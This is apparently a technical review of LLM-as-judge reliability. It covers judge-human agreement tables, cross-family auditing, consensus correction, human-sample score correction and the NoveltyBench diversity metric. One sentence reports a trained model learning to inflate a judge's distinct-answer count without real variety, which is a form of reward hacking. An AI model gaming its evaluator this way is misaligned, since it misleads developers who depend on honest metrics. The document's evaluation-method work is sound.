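Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether judges that agree with each other also agree with people. In one of their datasets, three people rated each of 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages to questions about health, finance and daily life. Five judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated the same answers. The table gives the average correlation between two individual raters.

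| Quality rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer meets the task's checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer contains invented content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On language and invented content, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. An evaluator who saw only the agreement between judges would think them as reliable as human raters. On the checkable requirements, the judges agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

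Mukherjee and colleagues then averaged the judges' scores and compared the result with the mean of two people's scores. They compared the held-out third person's scores with the same mean, so that the judges and the person had the same target. They report angles between sets of scores. The table gives the cosines of these angles, which are correlations, and adds a calculation of how well the mean of five people would do, based on how well two people agree.

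| Quality rated | One judge | Five judges | One person | Five people (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable requirements | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Invented content | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

By extrapolation, an unlimited panel of similar judges would reach only 0.64, 0.40 and 0.43. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no panel of these judges, however large, would match a single person on the last two qualities. They are right, but the shortfalls are only 0.03 and 0.01. The comparison with five people is more damaging. Averaging people helps a lot because their errors are mostly separate, while averaging judges soon stops helping because they differ from people in the same way.

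The result may not hold everywhere, because it rests on one checkable quality and two that are more subjective, in languages that models often handle less well than English. Mukherjee and colleagues also tested for family bias on a second dataset of health answers and found none. The judges agreed there for some other reason, and excluding related judges would not have changed that.

### A second model that checks the first

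Another approach is to have a model review the verdict. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a version without a second model, in which the judge analyses its own verdict for bias and then reconsiders it. This could catch a slip, but it would not correct a mistaken belief, because the model doing the review has the same belief.

In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a model from one family review the answers of a model from another. Qwen2.5-72B answered multiple-choice questions whose prompts contained a misleading cue, such as a claim that most people had chosen B. The auditor then read the question, Qwen's reasoning and its answer, and gave the final verdict without being told to look for bias.

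Qwen alone was right 80.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.4% with GPT-4o as the only auditor, and to 88.4% with a different auditor for each kind of cue. Most of the gain therefore came from matching the auditor to the bias, which requires knowing what the bias is. Wang and colleagues assume the evaluator already knows this, but in practice the evaluator is often still trying to find it out.

Kimi K2.5 was the best judge but not the best auditor. When the prompt cited expert opinion for a wrong answer, Kimi alone was right 82% of the time and Qwen alone 66.5%, but the pair was right only 50% of the time when Kimi audited Qwen. Kimi's behaviour also differed most from that of the other models, so being different is not enough to make a model a good auditor.

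The evidence that an auditor should come from another model family is weaker than the overall gain suggests, because the comparison changed both the auditor and the model being audited. In the same-family pair, a small Qwen model answered and the large one audited, while in the cross-family pairs the large Qwen answered. Wang and colleagues also tested only misleading cues in the prompt, so their results don't show whether an auditor would correct self-preference.

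### Pulling judges toward a consensus

A correction can also come after the verdicts. In *UDA* (2026), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, ten models answered the same prompts and judged each other's answers. Each judge's verdicts produced a set of Elo ratings, which rise after a win and fall after a loss. A small neural network then adjusted the size of each rise or fall, based partly on how closely each answer resembled the judge's own. It learned, without human labels, to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average across all ten judges.

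On 100 new prompts, the correction made the judges' ratings 63.4% less spread out and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. Self-preference also shrank. Before the correction, judges rated their own answers anywhere from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the other judges. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above.

However, the plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings had a 0.89 correlation with human ratings, higher than that of the typical corrected judge. Anyone who has already run all ten judges could average their ratings instead. The correction is more useful for someone who wants to train the network once and then rely on a single judge. The correlations are fairly uncertain because they are based on only ten models.

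Increasing agreement among judges can make them worse at matching human ratings. When the researchers removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with each other even more closely, but their correlation with people fell to 0.510, below its starting value. An evaluator without human ratings would have preferred this worse method because the judges agreed more.

The same thing can happen when most judges share a bias, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose eight of ten judges overrate answers with bulleted lists by one point and the other two rate them correctly. The consensus is 0.8 points too high. Moving every judge halfway towards it reduces the eight biased judges' error to 0.9 but gives the two accurate ones an error of 0.4. The average is still 0.8 too high, and the disagreement that could have revealed the bias is smaller.

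### Correcting scores with human ratings

Human ratings can correct a shared error because they come from outside the group of judges. People need to rate only a random sample of the answers to estimate the judge's average error, which the evaluator can then subtract from the full set of scores.

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers from each of two models, one of which is related to the judge, and people rate 100 of each model's answers.

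| | Judge's relative | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average, all 1,000 answers | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Judge's average, the sample of 100 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| People's average, the same 100 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Judge's excess | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Corrected average | 8.2 − 0.7 = 7.5 | 7.9 − 0.1 = 7.8 |

The correction reverses the ranking of the two models, but it works here only because people rated both. Subtracting the overall excess of 0.4 from both scores would have left the model related to the judge ahead by the same 0.3 points, so each model in a comparison needs its own sample of human ratings.

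The sample also has to be large enough. If the difference between the judge's score and the human rating has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 100 ratings per model give a margin of error of about ±0.4 on the gap between the models, which is larger than the 0.3-point gap itself. With 400 ratings per model, the margin is about ±0.2.

A judge whose scores correlate weakly with human ratings can make the estimate less precise. If judge scores and human ratings each have variance v and correlate at r, their difference has variance 2v(1 − r). When r is below 0.5, this exceeds v, so subtracting the judge's scores in full gives a noisier result than using the human ratings alone, and the evaluator should give the judge's scores less weight. Most of the individual judges in the table above fall below 0.5.

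Subtraction corrects a model's average but not the verdicts on individual answers, so it doesn't make the judge a safe source of training rewards. Improving those verdicts requires changing the judge. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three judges on human labels for the health answers. The judges then used a wider range of scores, but their scores hardly moved closer to people's. Showing a trained judge some human-rated examples along with each answer worked better, though they tried this on only one model. Its correlation with human scores reached 0.184, which is higher than GPT-5.5's 0.123 but still very low.

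Developers who adjust a judge's prompt to match human verdicts should then test it on examples they didn't use to adjust it. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends this because a prompt can fit one set of examples without working on new ones.

*The Stability Trap* (2026) advises auditors to check every requirement they can with code and to use judges only for questions of meaning. It also found that judges can repeat the same verdict while giving different reasons, so stable verdicts are weak evidence of sound judgment.

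### Google's guidance on auditing judges

Google published guidance in October 2026 that combines several of these checks, as reported by Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google advises measuring whether a judge gives the same output the same score each time, comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, and using more than one judge. For the last of these, it suggests giving each criterion to a separate evaluator, so that good formatting can't raise the score for accuracy, and having at least two models grade the same output.

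Google recommends measures that correct for chance when comparing a judge with experts. If 95 of 100 answers are acceptable and a judge passes all 100, it agrees with the experts 95% of the time but misses all five unacceptable answers. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of this kind, gives the judge a score of (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0, because the agreement expected by chance is also 95%.

The advice on using several judges is less well supported. Google says that agreement between models can help teams notice, without immediate human review, when evaluation quality is slipping. Growing disagreement between two models is a useful warning. But Mukherjee and colleagues and *UDA* show that models can agree well, or even increasingly well, while they disagree with people. Teams therefore have to keep comparing the judge's verdicts with people's after it goes into use.

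### Counting distinct good answers

An evaluator can detect collapse by drawing several answers to each open-ended prompt, discarding the bad ones and counting how many different ones remain. *NoveltyBench* (2025) is a benchmark built for this purpose. Each model answers a prompt ten times, and a classifier trained on human judgments groups answers that a user would regard as essentially the same. The 20 leading models tested were much less varied than human writers, and larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family.

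*NoveltyBench* also combines variety and quality into one score, which represents a user who keeps asking for another answer. After each answer, the user continues with probability 0.8, and an answer has value only if it differs from all the earlier ones. For ten answers,

utility = 0.224 × sum of (0.8^(i − 1) × quality of answer i, or 0 if it repeats an earlier answer)

where i is the answer's position and 0.224 makes the weights add up to 1. The table applies this to the earlier example of one story told ten times and ten different stories, and adds ten bad ones.

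| Ten answers to one prompt | Average quality | Distinct answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same good story ten times | 8.5 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Ten different good stories | 8.3 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Ten different bad stories | 1.9 | 10 | 1.9 |

The utility score ranks one good story told ten times far below ten different good ones, but it can't distinguish the repeated story from ten bad ones. Developers should therefore publish average quality and the number of distinct good answers separately, even if they also combine them.

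The count needs a standard of comparison. A model that chose evenly among ten equally good answers would give, on average, about 6.5 different ones in ten tries (10 × (1 − 0.9^10)), so a count below ten doesn't prove collapse. The best comparison is the same number of answers from people or the base model, sorted the same way. The comparison should also use the settings that users get, because a higher temperature could make a model look more varied than it is in use.

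Judge errors can still enter through the quality threshold. In *NoveltyBench*, a reward model scores quality, and if it undervalues unusual answers, it will make a varied model look worse. People should rate a sample of the unusual answers, including some that fell below the threshold. They should also check how answers are grouped, particularly if developers train on the count, because the model trained by Lee and colleagues learned to get a higher count from the judge without using more approaches.

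To test whether a model adapts to its users, evaluators can ask the same question on behalf of people with different stated values and record how often the advice fits the person. Repeated sampling of one prompt doesn't show this.

### Remedies compared

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders | Preference for a position | All preferences about content; false ties on clear cases |
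| Disguised authorship | Recognition and familiar wording | Agreement with the judge's own answer |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Careless mistakes, some style bias | Mistaken beliefs; preference for length |
| Choice on separate qualities | An overall impression that sways every rating | A preference that persists on each quality |
| Panel without relatives | Individual errors and family bias | Errors that all the judges share |
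| Auditor from another family | Some errors caused by misleading cues | Errors the auditor shares or adds; self-preference untested |
| Pull toward consensus | Unusual preferences of single judges | The majority's bias |
| Human-rated sample | Average error for each model | Errors on single answers; raters' own biases |
| Answer key or code | Errors on checkable questions | Everything that needs judgment |
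| Count of distinct good answers | Undetected mode collapse | Biased quality scores; poor fit to individual users |
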